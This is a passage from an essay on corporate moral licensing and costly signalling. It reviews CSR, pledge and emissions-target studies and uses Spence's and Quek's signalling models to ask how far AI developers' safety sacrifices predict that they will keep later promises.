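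If strengths measure good conduct poorly, studies that rely on them are likely to miss a real effect of good conduct. The results for CSI are more reliable, which is another reason to take the persistence of harm seriously.

KLD's strengths also have little in common with the costly commitments that AI developers have made. They include generous giving, recycling, volunteer programmes and support for housing. The strength closest to giving up freedom of action is probably a no-layoff policy, which KLD stopped counting in 1994. KLD lists military work as a concern, along with alcohol, gambling and tobacco, so a company that turned down a weapons contract would have earned no strength for it. Studies based on KLD ratings can test whether a general habit of good works predicts better conduct, but they provide almost no evidence about whether one expensive refusal does.

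Company size also complicates the comparison, because a bigger company has more chances to do both good and harm. Kotchen and Moon found that firms with more assets tended to have more strengths. They also cite research by Strike, Gao and Bansal, which found that among large US firms, those that operated in more countries had more strengths and more concerns. Kotchen and Moon adjust for assets, sales and staff numbers, but not for how closely the press watches a firm.

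### Fraud and fines

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using records of offences instead of opinions about firms. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Corporate Misconduct* (Velte, 2026) reviewed 54 studies that compared CSR with fraud, corrected accounts and enforcement by regulators. Fifteen studies found that firms with better CSR performance were less likely to commit financial fraud, and only a couple found the reverse. The result appeared in both China and the United States, where most of the research took place.

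Results were much less clear for misconduct connected with corporate social responsibility (CSR) itself. Two studies found that firms with better CSR performance committed less of this misconduct, and one found that they committed more. Only 13 of the 54 studies looked at whether misconduct affects later CSR. Most found that firms did more CSR after misconduct, as the penance effect predicts, but several found that they did less.

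A company that reports a safety test it never finished misleads the public about its own conduct, much as a company with fraudulent accounts does. Firms that are honest about their accounts may therefore be honest about their safety tests as well. The fraud studies are little help in predicting whether a company will openly drop a promise because it has become expensive.

Velte acknowledges that his review counts how many studies found a significant result in each direction but doesn't measure how large the effects were. This is an important limitation because ten studies that each found a trivial effect would outweigh one that found a large effect. He partly compensated by counting the studies with the biggest samples twice. The review also covers only peer-reviewed English-language journals, which may be more willing to publish a clear result than a null result.

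The title of *The dark side of CSR* suggests a much less favourable conclusion than Velte's. The study covers 923 US firms between 2002 and 2022 and counts the penalties of at least $5,000 that regulators imposed on each. It examines what happens when a firm with a high social rating also pays an outside company to check its CSR report, a service called *CSR assurance*. Only 10% of the firm-years had such assurance. The idea is that an outside check makes the firm's good image more convincing, so managers worry less about damaging it. Volkswagen, for example, paid the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to verify its CSR information and still cheated on emissions tests.

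The study's figures support a much weaker claim than its conclusion that highly rated firms with assurance go on to commit more misconduct. If the level of penalties for firms with low ratings and no assurance is set at 100 on the study's scale, then, other things being equal, the level is about 94 for firms with high ratings and no assurance, about 80 for firms with low ratings and assurance, and about 99 for firms with both high ratings and assurance.

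Highly rated firms with assurance did almost exactly as well as low-rated firms without it, and about 5% worse than highly rated firms without it. Most of the apparent harm comes from comparing them with low-rated firms that had assurance. Those firms account for only 108 of the 8,749 firm-years, so a very small number of unusual companies could have created that contrast.

Before any adjustment, highly rated firms with assurance had many more penalties than highly rated firms without it. But their typical sales were about two and a half times as large, and a large company has more factories and offices for regulators to inspect. Adjusting for sales removes most of the difference. The study also adjusts for industry and year, but unlike Kotchen and Moon's, it doesn't compare each firm with its own past. Lasting differences between companies that buy assurance and those that don't could explain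 what remains.

To get closer to cause and effect, the study uses sudden cuts in import tariffs. Earlier research suggested that firms facing new foreign competitors buy less assurance because they want to reveal less about themselves. Penalties fell in the affected industries after the cuts, which the study takes as a sign that less assurance meant less licensing. But new competition changes many things about a company, such as its output and workforce, and any of these could reduce violations.

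Raters also disagree about which companies are good, so the reliability of a finding about good companies depends on whose ratings it uses. When the study replaced its usual ratings, from the data company Refinitiv, with KLD's, the extra misconduct linked to having both a high rating and assurance fell by about a third and was only weakly significant. The KLD data stopped in 2019, so the different period may account for some of the change.

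### Decisions that customers can't easily judge

Adding up all of a firm's misconduct may hide the most useful distinction, between conduct that outsiders can judge and conduct that they can't. Researchers tested this with recalls of US consumer products in the years up to 2014. A company recalling a faulty product can offer customers a full refund or replacement, or something cheaper such as a repair kit or a discount on the next purchase. It also has to decide whether to recall the product proactively or passively.

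Companies with strong records of corporate social responsibility were more likely to offer full compensation but less likely to recall products proactively. The researchers had predicted this split because they think a good record encourages consistent conduct when a decision is easy to judge, but licenses worse conduct when it isn't. A full refund is plainly more generous than a repair kit, so offering less would clearly contradict the company's good image. It is much harder to tell whether a company should have acted sooner, since that depends on what it knew about the fault and when.

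This fits the moral credentials account, but it fits less well with the laboratory evidence on ambiguous acts from Rotella and colleagues. A strength of the recall study is that it covers real decisions by senior managers with a lot of money at stake, but it can't show what the managers were thinking. They might delay announcing a fault because a company with an excellent reputation has more to lose, without feeling that its past good conduct licensed the delay.

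Either explanation would worry someone who relies on a developer's visible sacrifice. Some safety promises, such as publishing a report, are easy to check. Others, such as securing model weights or testing a model thoroughly before release, are hard to check, and these are where outsiders need the most help. The recall results suggest that a strong public record might be a good sign for the promises that are easy to check but a poor sign for the rest.

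### Falling back from a good year

Managers also judge their firm against a standard, and their responses may produce both licensing and penance. In *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*, Perkins, Liu and colleagues used a firm's past social performance and that of its competitors to estimate the level its managers would expect. They predicted that managers of a firm below this benchmark would feel that the firm's image, and then their own, had suffered, and would try to do better. Managers of a firm above it would feel better about themselves and relax their efforts.

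The ratings followed this pattern. The paper's *Supplementary Document* gives results for about 7,400 firm-years, including a version that uses only competitors as the benchmark. In that version, the CSR score of a firm ten points above its competitors would fall by about 1.2 points the following year, compared with a firm at the benchmark, and its CSI score would rise by about 4.2. For a firm ten points below, the CSR score would rise by about 1.4 points and the CSI score would fall by about 1.6. The results were in the same direction with RepRisk, an index of companies' exposure to scandal that draws on more than 100,000 public sources.

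Luck could produce much of this pattern without any psychology. A firm that scores unusually well because nothing went wrong that year will probably score lower the next, and a firm that had an unusually bad year will probably improve. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is a particular concern here because the researchers measured the change in each firm's score from one year to the next. The RepRisk results look very much like it. A firm's exposure rose the next year by about one point for each point it had been below the benchmark, so a quiet year was almost no help in predicting the year after.

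Some of the evidence is harder to attribute to luck. Firms above the benchmark slipped further under chief executives whose values centred on achievement and control, and less when short-term investors, who tend to limit what a chief executive can do, owned more of the shares. In the same paper's experiments, people's view of the firm's image affected their view of their own morality, which in turn affected how responsibly they chose to act. The experiments show that this psychological process is possible, but not how much of the pattern in the ratings it explains.

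Whether the cause is licensing or luck, a firm that has just done unusually well will probably look somewhat less impressive a year later. Based on the CSR figures, it would lose only about an eighth of its lead and stay well above its competitors. An AI developer will therefore probably behave less well than its most admired moment suggests, though that moment may still be a good sign.

Several studies found that licensing varies with the chief executive. Ormiston and Wong found more of it under executives who displayed their morality, and Perkins and colleagues found more under those who valued achievement and control. *The Conditional Effect of CEO Organizational Identification on the CSR-CSIR Interrelationship* (2020) found that, among S&P 500 firms from 2006 to 2016, both licensing and penance were stronger under chief executives who identified closely with their company. Founders run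 several of the leading AI developers and are likely to identify very closely with their companies. None of these studies can separate the effect of an executive's character from that of the kind of firm that would hire such a person, but together they suggest that outsiders should consider who made the sacrifice and who will decide whether to keep the next promise.

The main studies compare as follows.

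| Study | Sample | Order found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ormiston and Wong | 49 firms from the 2002 Fortune 500 | More CSR, then more CSI | Very small sample of firms with heavy press coverage |
| Kotchen and Moon | 2,914 US firms, 1991–2005 | More CSI, then more CSR | At most three years of ratings for most firms |
| Kang, Germann and Grewal | More than 4,500 firms, up to 19 years | More CSI, then more CSR; no support for insurance | Shows timing but not motive |
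| Shao and colleagues | 1,820 firms, 1991–2013 | More CSR, then less CSI; more CSI, then more of both | KLD strengths are a poor guide to conduct |
| Velte | Review of 54 studies, mostly of Chinese and US firms | Better CSR performance, less financial fraud | Counts significant results and ignores their size |
| *The dark side of CSR* | 923 US firms, 2002–2022 | High rating plus assurance, then slightly more penalties than a high rating alone | Main contrast depends on 108 firm-years |
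| Product-recall study | US consumer recalls up to 2014 | More CSR, then more full refunds but fewer proactive recalls | Companies with good reputations may have other reasons to delay |
| Perkins and colleagues | About 7,400 firm-years | Above the benchmark, then less CSR and more CSI; below it, the reverse | Regression to the mean could produce much of the pattern |

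## Do companies that sign public pledges behave better than those that do not?

Few of the prosocial acts that KLD counts are promises. Other researchers have studied firms that signed a public code, set themselves a target with a deadline, or began to publish reports on their social conduct. These acts are closer to an AI developer's safety promises, because the firm says beforehand what it will do and outsiders can compare that with what it did. A simple comparison of firms that signed with firms that didn't can mislead, because firms choose whether to sign, and those that do are often unusual to begin with.

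### Who signs

Jennifer Nash studied the environmental codes that US trade associations impose on their members and found them only in industries that the public and the government regarded as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Firms within such an industry have different reasons to join. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a large firm with a famous name suffers most from the industry's bad reputation. Such a firm may therefore sign up even if its smaller rivals do nothing. A firm that pollutes more than its rivals can learn from cleaner members and, after an accident, cite its membership as evidence that it was following accepted practice.

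*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes adverse selection and moral hazard as two of the main dangers for voluntary programmes. In adverse selection, the firms with the most to hide are keen to join. In moral hazard, firms relax once they have joined, adopting the code on paper but skipping the expensive parts.

Comparing signers with similar firms that did not sign is enough to forecast how signers will behave. To find out whether signing changed a firm, researchers have to compare it with its own past or with a firm that was on a similar trend. The studies below include both kinds of comparison, and the two questions can have different answers.

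### A code that nobody checked

The main US trade body for chemical companies, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989. A gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the decade. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Members had to keep reducing their waste but could decide by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel members, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

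US factories must report their toxic emissions to the government. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, then compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. Their data cover 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

The members were larger and better known than other chemical firms, and they polluted more than firms of similar size in the same type of business. They then improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members increased their annual emissions cuts by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by only about 2.

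When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox therefore conclude only that the programme doesn't seem to have made its members better, and don't insist that it made them worse. They also suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to firms outside it and pushed those firms to improve. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

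Responsible Care is also an imperfect test of what signing a pledge shows about a company, because many members already belonged to the association in the 1980s and had to accept the programme or leave. Their membership is weaker evidence of their attitude to safety than a fresh decision to sign would be.

### Joining the UN's club

Joining the United Nations Global Compact is a new decision for a firm, but an easy one. The chief executive sends a letter supporting principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. The firm then files a yearly progress report that nobody verifies. For most of the Compact's first decade, a firm could go four years without filing before it lost its membership. Thrall (2021) notes more broadly that public bodies have little ability to monitor multinational companies with complicated operations.

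Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, followed 2,950 listed US firms from 2000 to 2010, only 42 of which were members of the UN Global Compact. They used the KLD ratings for the environment and human rights, and analyzed strengths and concerns separately. Even before they joined, future members had more strengths and more concerns than other firms.

To remove these existing differences, Berliner and Prakash compared the change in each member's ratings after it joined with the change at non-members over the same years. Members gained about 1.1 more strengths and 0.5 more concerns than non-members. This method fails if members' ratings were already changing differently from non-members' ratings, for example because members' business was becoming more controversial. Berliner and Prakash therefore matched each member with five non-members of similar size and profitability.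 Both increases shrank by about a third but remained clear.

They also tried to isolate the part of the decision to join that came from imitation, using the number of other firms in the same sector that had already joined. The estimated increases in both strengths and concerns were much larger with this method. It works only if other firms' decisions to join have no separate link with the firm's own record, which is doubtful. Companies in a sector may rush to join because critics have started to attack all of them.

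Berliner and Prakash argue that companies can earn strengths through cheap steps such as adopting a human rights policy or starting a recycling programme, but must change the business itself to remove a concern. On that reading, members took the easy steps while their harder problems got worse. Alternatively, joining may attract attention, so that analysts notice more faults. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and found that analysts scrutinised members' strengths more closely, but not their concerns. However, the test could compare firms only within broad sectors, not with their own past.

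Earlier studies had been more favourable to the Compact. Berliner and Prakash cite one by Bernhagen and Mitchell of the world's 2,000 largest companies, which found that Compact members were more likely to have internal human rights policies. The study did not account for differences between the firms that join and those that don't. A written policy is also one of the easiest ways for a firm to show that it supports the Compact, so the finding is weak evidence of how the firm treats people.

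### The Business Roundtable's statement

In August 2019, 181 members of the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives of large US companies, signed a statement on the purpose of a corporation, promising to deliver value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, checked 141 of the publicly traded signers against government records for 2018 and 2020. They drew a comparison group from 3,961 other publicly traded firms, weighted so that the group as a whole resembled the signers in size, profitability, growth and debt.

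Signers were 21.2 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to break a federal rule in a given year. Just over half of the yearly records in the weighted sample included a violation, so the rates were roughly 65% for signers and 44% for the comparison group. Signers were also 14.3 points more likely to break labour rules and 10.8 points more likely to break environmental rules, and they emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue. Their compliance did not improve relative to the comparison group after they signed. Signing was therefore evidence against legal compliance, with a likelihood ratio below 1.

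Most of these violations were minor. The median fine for a workplace safety offence was under $10,000, and Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no difference between signers and other firms in major labour settlements or financial misconduct. Signers may also have had more sites to inspect than other companies of the same market value. The result held when the researchers measured size by assets or number of employees, but that only partly answers this objection. The data could also understate signers' violations, because signers spent much more on lobbying and well-connected firms may escape some penalties.

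Neither the chief executives who signed the statement nor investors seem to have expected it to cost the companies much. Almost none of the chief executives asked their boards for approval before signing, according to research by Bebchuk and Tallarita that Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite. Share prices and trading volumes hardly moved in the days around the announcement.

Rating agencies nevertheless scored the signers above their peers. In separate work on investment funds, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022) found that such ratings rise with the amount a firm discloses voluntarily, but do not correlate with its compliance record or its actual carbon emissions. An observer who took both the signature and the rating as evidence of good behavior would have been counting the company's own publicity twice.

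Another 59 companies signed later, after seeing how the public had reacted. The 40 with available data were no different from non-signers, though a moderate difference could go undetected in such a small group. Raghunandan and Rajgopal argue that the original signers took a bigger risk, since investors might have punished them, and so must have had a stronger reason to sign. The pattern was the opposite for the White House pledges on AI, where early signers scored better. In both cases, signing early suggests a strong motive, which may be that the company already does what the pledge asks or that it badly needs the good publicity.

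Dammann and Lawrence (2024) found that after Russia invaded Ukraine, companies that had signed the 2019 statement were more likely than other public corporations to end their business in Russia, though the difference was small. Leaving a country is more expensive than breaking fewer minor rules. But companies were under intense public pressure to leave, and a firm that responds to such pressure won't necessarily keep a promise that the public isn't monitoring.

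### Targets with a date

A corporate target for cutting carbon emissions is easier to judge than a statement of purpose because it specifies an amount and a deadline. Lu (2025) examined 1,041 firms whose targets ended in 2020. Of these, 88 (9%) missed their targets, and the targets of another 320 (31%) disappeared.

When 2020 arrived, the financial statements of Finnair, Finland's national airline, no longer mentioned the goal it had set for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). By then, the airline had adopted two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

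The share of firms that kept their promises depends heavily on how disappeared targets are counted. If all 633 firms whose targets neither failed nor disappeared met them, the share is 61% when disappearances count as broken promises. It rises to 88% when firms whose targets disappeared are left out, because 88 of the remaining 721 firms failed.

Lu's figures have no comparison group of firms without targets, so they can't show whether setting a target made firms cut their emissions. Some targets may also have been easy, and the pandemic probably helped firms meet them by reducing travel and production in 2020.

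Companies that missed their emissions targets faced almost no consequences. The media covered only three of the 88 that failed, investors did not react significantly, and the firms' environmental ratings did not fall. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that newspapers tended to rely on company disclosures when they reported an outcome. A company that did not disclose its failure could therefore expect little coverage.

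*Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk. Having a target therefore does little to set a large company apart.

### Better conduct or a better image?

The main evidence that such companies do behave better comes from firms that publish reports on their social and environmental conduct. Christensen (2016), in *Corporate Accountability Reporting and High-Profile Misconduct*, found that firms faced fewer lawsuits over scandals such as bribery and discrimination in the year after they issued a report. He argues that a firm that has to describe its conduct in public starts to take its commitments seriously. Collecting the information could also help managers notice problems earlier.

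Reitmaier, Schultze and Vollmer (2024), in *Corporate responsibility and corporate misbehavior*, suggest another explanation, that a report may improve a company's image enough to make people less inclined to sue it, without changing its conduct. They therefore measured misconduct by critical press coverage instead of lawsuits. In a sample of the world's 500 largest companies between 2003 and 2013, firms with more past misconduct were more likely to publish a report, and firms that published one had more misconduct afterwards.

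Both studies may be right about what they measured. Lawsuits and press stories count only the misconduct that somebody decided to pursue, and a long report gives journalists more to check. But if reports worked mainly by improving a company's image, critical coverage should have fallen along with the lawsuits, and Reitmaier and colleagues found that it rose. Christensen's result is therefore some evidence of better conduct, though too little to outweigh the other studies.

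Reitmaier and colleagues also looked at clothing companies after the 2013 Rana Plaza disaster, in which a building full of garment factories collapsed in Bangladesh. Many companies then signed an accord for better working conditions. The signers had more misconduct than other textile firms both before and after 2013, and the gap widened after they signed. The disaster gives a clean starting date for the comparison because nobody in the industry could have planned for it. But companies still decided for themselves whether to sign, and those with the most exposure in Bangladesh had the most reason to, so selection remains a problem.

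The misconduct in this comparison covers corruption, pollution and labour abuses anywhere in the world, so the signers may have kept their word about Bangladeshi factories and behaved badly elsewhere. The comparison is therefore a fairly direct test of whether one commitment predicts conduct in other areas, though a poor test of the accord itself. Signing did not predict better conduct among these companies.

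### Outside checks and the power to punish

Later changes to Responsible Care's rules made it a better test of what makes a pledge work. In 2002 an industry spokesman responded to the criticism by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to join a security programme with outside verification (The Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In 2005 the programme introduced outside monitoring. Berliner and Prakash cite research by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, who found that members then began to pollute less than non-members.

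This is the most persuasive comparison available because it covers the same programme in the same industry. Other things changed over those years too, and part of the improvement may have come from firms leaving because they disliked inspections. Either way, membership had become a better sign of clean conduct, which is useful to an outsider making a forecast.

Evidence from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is more mixed. Its obligations resemble those of Responsible Care, but outside auditors check whether a site meets them. Of the studies that Berliner and Prakash review, one found that certified US sites complied better with clean-air law, and another found that they polluted less. A study of Mexican factories also found better compliance, though the factories reported it themselves. A study of British sites found no improvement in compliance, and a further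 study found little effect on environmental performance. Auditors examine a site's management system, not how much it pollutes, which may be why certified sites don't always pollute less. An audit of an AI developer could have the same gap if the auditor checked that the company had followed its testing procedure but not whether the tests were any good.

Government sponsorship doesn't seem to be enough without such checks. Berliner and Prakash compare two voluntary programmes run by US agencies. Members of an Environmental Protection Agency programme cut their toxic emissions more than other firms did, while members of the Department of Energy's Climate Wise programme appear to have done little they wouldn't have done anyway.

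The nuclear industry shows how a regulator can strengthen self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could give its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could legally close a plant. The institute did this twice, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because there were few companies and regulation limited competition between them. There are also few AI developers, but they compete fiercely.

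King and Lenox concluded that a programme needs "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge each firm. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. Trade associations can't easily apply that kind of pressure, partly because US antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

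None of these studies isolates the effect of threatening to expel members. Responsible Care's rules allowed expulsion throughout its unsuccessful first decade, and the Global Compact expelled firms only for failing to file reports, never for the conduct the reports described. So a threat that is never used, or that applies only to paperwork, does little. It remains unknown whether a credible threat would work without outside checks, and it is hard to see how it could, since the programme would not know whom to expel.

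Even researchers need data from outside the company. King and Lenox could study chemical firms because the law required factories to publish their emissions every year, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

Strict rules also affect who signs. Berliner and Prakash warn that few firms may join a programme with demanding checks. But careless firms have good reason to avoid inspections and almost none to avoid signing a letter of support, so outsiders can learn more from membership in a small, strict programme than in a popular one.

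## When does the price of a commitment make it informative?

Inspections deter careless firms more than careful ones, which follows a general rule from economics. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence asked how an employer can tell good workers from bad ones before hiring them. Every applicant can claim to be good, so the claim is weak evidence. But employers can also see how much education an applicant has, and education takes time, money and effort.

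In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 unit for the employer and others produce 2. Each unit of education costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger ones half as much. Spence assumes that education doesn't make anyone more productive. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Weaker workers would have to spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so they don't get the education. Stronger workers do, because it costs them only 0.75. Only the stronger workers therefore have the education, as the employer expected. The same happens wherever the employer sets the bar between 1 and 2 units, because everybody would clear a lower bar and nobody would try to clear a higher one.

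Economists call an act like this a *costly signal*. It reveals a quality of the sender because a sender without that quality would find the sacrifice too large. Even a very large sacrifice can reveal nothing if it is equally large for everyone.

### The price and the reward

Imagine two AI developers, one that means to keep its safety promises and one that doesn't. Each can turn down a military contract that would bring a profit of 14. The sincere company dislikes the work and would give up 8 to avoid doing it, so refusing leaves it only 6 worse off. The insincere company doesn't mind the work, so refusing leaves it 14 worse off.

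Suppose customers and recruits admire the refusal, and their admiration is worth 10 to either company. The sincere company refuses and comes out 4 ahead. The insincere one would lose 4 by refusing, so it takes the contract, and an observer can tell the two apart. If the reward rises to 20, the sincere company gains 14 by refusing and the insincere one gains 6. Both refuse, and the observer can't tell them apart, even though the contract is the same as before. If the reward is only 5, neither refuses, and the observer again can't tell them apart. Refusing distinguishes the two companies only when the reward is between 6 and 14.

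In practice, companies of the same kind differ in what refusing costs them, so the signal usually weakens gradually. Suppose the cost is spread evenly from 2 to 10 for sincere companies and from 8 to 20 for insincere ones. The averages are still 6 and 14. The results below assume that half of all companies are sincere.

| Reward for refusing | Sincere companies that refuse | Insincere companies that refuse | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a company that refuses is sincere |
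|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 17% | 6 | 86% |
| 14 | 100% | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

An observer therefore has to estimate what a company gained from a sacrifice as well as what it gave up. The gain tends to grow once people start to treat the sacrifice as a good sign. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies Goodhart's law to AI developers' public gestures. Under that law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If customers and officials began to reward developers for refusing military work, refusals would become more common and less informative.

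Spence also describes a stable situation in which everyone gets the education because employers assume that anyone without it is less productive. Education then doesn't help employers distinguish between applicants, but every applicant still needs it. Safety frameworks may be becoming uninformative in the same way. Anthropic stood out when it published the first one. Now that most leading developers have one, a company without a framework looks careless, so even a careless company has a reason to publish one.

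Employers in Spence's model correct their mistakes because they eventually find out how good each worker is. People who trust a developer because it made a sacrifice seldom find out whether it tested its models properly or protected their weights, so their belief could stay wrong for years.

Sometimes every available commitment is either too easy to be informative or too demanding to make. Spence shows that if education came only in blocks of 1 or 3 units, one unit would be too little to separate more productive workers from less productive ones, and three would be too much for anyone to find worthwhile. Similarly, a developer that wants to prove its sincerity may find that any rival could match a donation to safety research, but that going a year without new models would ruin it.

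### Four ways to bear a cost

In Spence's model, workers bear the cost of a signal before the employer decides anything. The cost of a commitment can also come later, or only if the sender breaks its word. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) classifies signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether the amount depends on what the sender does next.

| | Sender pays regardless | Amount depends on what the sender does next |
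|---|---|---|
| Sender pays now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Sender pays later | Installment costs | Tying hands |

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies these four mechanisms to AI. It defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down. That definition fits tying hands best, since a sender bears sunk and installment costs even if it keeps its word.

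A developer ties its hands when it publicly promises to test its models, because breaking the promise would damage its reputation. The promise constrains the developer only if people would notice a breach and punish the developer by more than it gained. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes this point about states, whose gains from breaking their word could far exceed any loss of reputation if AI gave them overwhelming power. The punishment can also be close to zero, as it was for the firms that missed their emissions targets.

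A developer sinks costs when it builds an expensive testing facility, since it can't get the money back whatever it does afterwards. An insincere company might still imitate such a commitment. In the example above, both companies valued admiration equally, but an insincere company may value trust more, because trust keeps regulators away while it cuts corners. If refusing were worth 10 to the sincere company and 20 to the insincere one, both would refuse, even though refusing costs the insincere one more than twice as much. *Demonstrating Restraint* reaches the same conclusion about states, since an aggressive state has more to gain than a peaceful one from calming its rivals.

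Installment costs fall due in the future. In Quek's example of an army base abroad, building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it for decades is an installment cost. For AI, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner suggest lasting arrangements that let outsiders verify what a system does. They also class Anthropic's delay of its first Claude model as an installment cost because the company gave up future revenue. But a company can often abandon a commitment before its later costs fall due. Quek points out that such a promise may need a second mechanism, such as a penalty for stopping, to be credible.

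A reducible cost is one the sender pays now but can recover by keeping its word. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow. This example is doubtful because a developer benefits from understanding its models better whether or not it keeps its promises, and a careless developer might make the same investment to fix faults faster. Spence saw this problem in education, which stops working as a signal if it is so useful that everyone wants it anyway.

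An escrow arrangement fits the definition better. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that a government could hand over assets, get them back if it honours its commitment and forfeit them if it doesn't. A developer could do the same with money. The sum would have to exceed what the company could gain by breaking the promise, and someone independent would have to decide whether the company had broken it.

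Quek surveyed 1,707 American adults to test how convincing people find each mechanism. Respondents read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 out of 10. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
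| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For every mechanism except reducible costs, a low cost was no more convincing than none. Even a high installment cost was not clearly more convincing than none, so people seem to discount costs that a sender promises to bear later. These ratings measure whether people believe senders, not whether senders keep their word, and the scenario was a threat between imaginary countries. Still, if the public ignores small sacrifices, companies have little reason to make them for show.

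### A price paid and a price promised

For someone judging a developer, the most useful of these distinctions is between a price the company has already paid and one it has only promised to pay. Suppose a company promises to halt its releases if its models become dangerous before its safeguards are ready. There is a one in five chance that this will happen, and halting would cost the company 100. If the company means to keep its promise, the expected cost is 20. If it would withdraw the promise instead, it would lose only some reputation, perhaps worth 10, so the expected cost is 2.

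The promise therefore costs the company that doesn't mean it a tenth as much, the reverse of what Spence's rule requires. The penalty for withdrawing would have to rise above 100 before both companies had the same reason to go through with the halt. Anthropic's pause commitment, which it later dropped, was a promise of this kind.

A price already paid doesn't bind the company afterwards. A developer that has lost a contract has no more money at stake in its next promise than before. It may have more reputation at stake, and Spence's model is too pessimistic about companies in this respect. He assumed that job seekers look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, but AI developers deal with the same governments, customers and recruits year after year.

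It can also be hard to judge how much a commitment has already cost a developer. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it decided not to release to the public because the model was so good at cyberattacks. Anthropic gave up general sales but let selected technology companies use the model to strengthen their defences. A public release might also have gone badly. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a business commentary, accepts that the caution was justified and notes that people apparently broke through the guardrails of a related model, Fable, soon after its release. Anthropic avoided that risk with Mythos Preview, so its net loss was probably smaller than the sales it gave up.

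A sacrifice is also weak evidence of how a company will respond to temptations much larger than the one it resisted. The Pentagon's AI awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million. A company that walks away from $200 million might not walk away from $20 billion. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the *power shift* problem, and pairs it with the *type shift* problem, in which the sender's intentions change, either because new people take over or the same people come to want different things.

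### Are people who pay to do good more trustworthy?

Experiments can test whether people who make a sacrifice behave better afterwards. Gneezy and colleagues asked whether a sacrifice changes the person who makes it, while Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, asked whether it reveals what the person was already like.

In an online experiment, about 1,200 people each had a partner who could watch what they did. In the first stage, some people could share money with a stranger. Others watched someone refuse to share and could pay to have that person punished, though the selfishness hadn't affected them. A third group had both opportunities, with different strangers. In the second stage, the partner decided how much money to entrust to the person, the experimenters tripled it, and the person decided how much to give back.

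When punishing was the only option, 41% did it. Their partners sent them 16 percentage points more of the available money than they sent non-punishers. The punishers also deserved more trust, since they returned 8 points more of what they received. Helping was a stronger sign of trustworthiness. Those who shared with the stranger got 39 points more from their partners and returned 25 points more than those who kept their money.

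The 25-point gap overstates what an observer learns from seeing someone help, because 81% of people helped. That puts helpers only about 5 points above the average person and non-helpers about 20 points below. Punishers were also about 5 points above the average. The most informative observation in the experiment was therefore that someone had an easy chance to help and didn't take it. Similarly, if nearly all AI developers take some easy safety step, outsiders should learn more about a developer that declines than about one that complies.

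When people could also help, only 30% punished, and punishing no longer predicted trustworthiness once the researchers accounted for helping. Partners still sent punishers 4 points more, which was slightly more trust than the punishers' behavior justified. How informative a gesture is therefore depends on what else the sender could have done. A developer that publicly condemns a reckless rival gives outsiders some reason to trust it, but much less if it has also declined to let independent experts test its own models.

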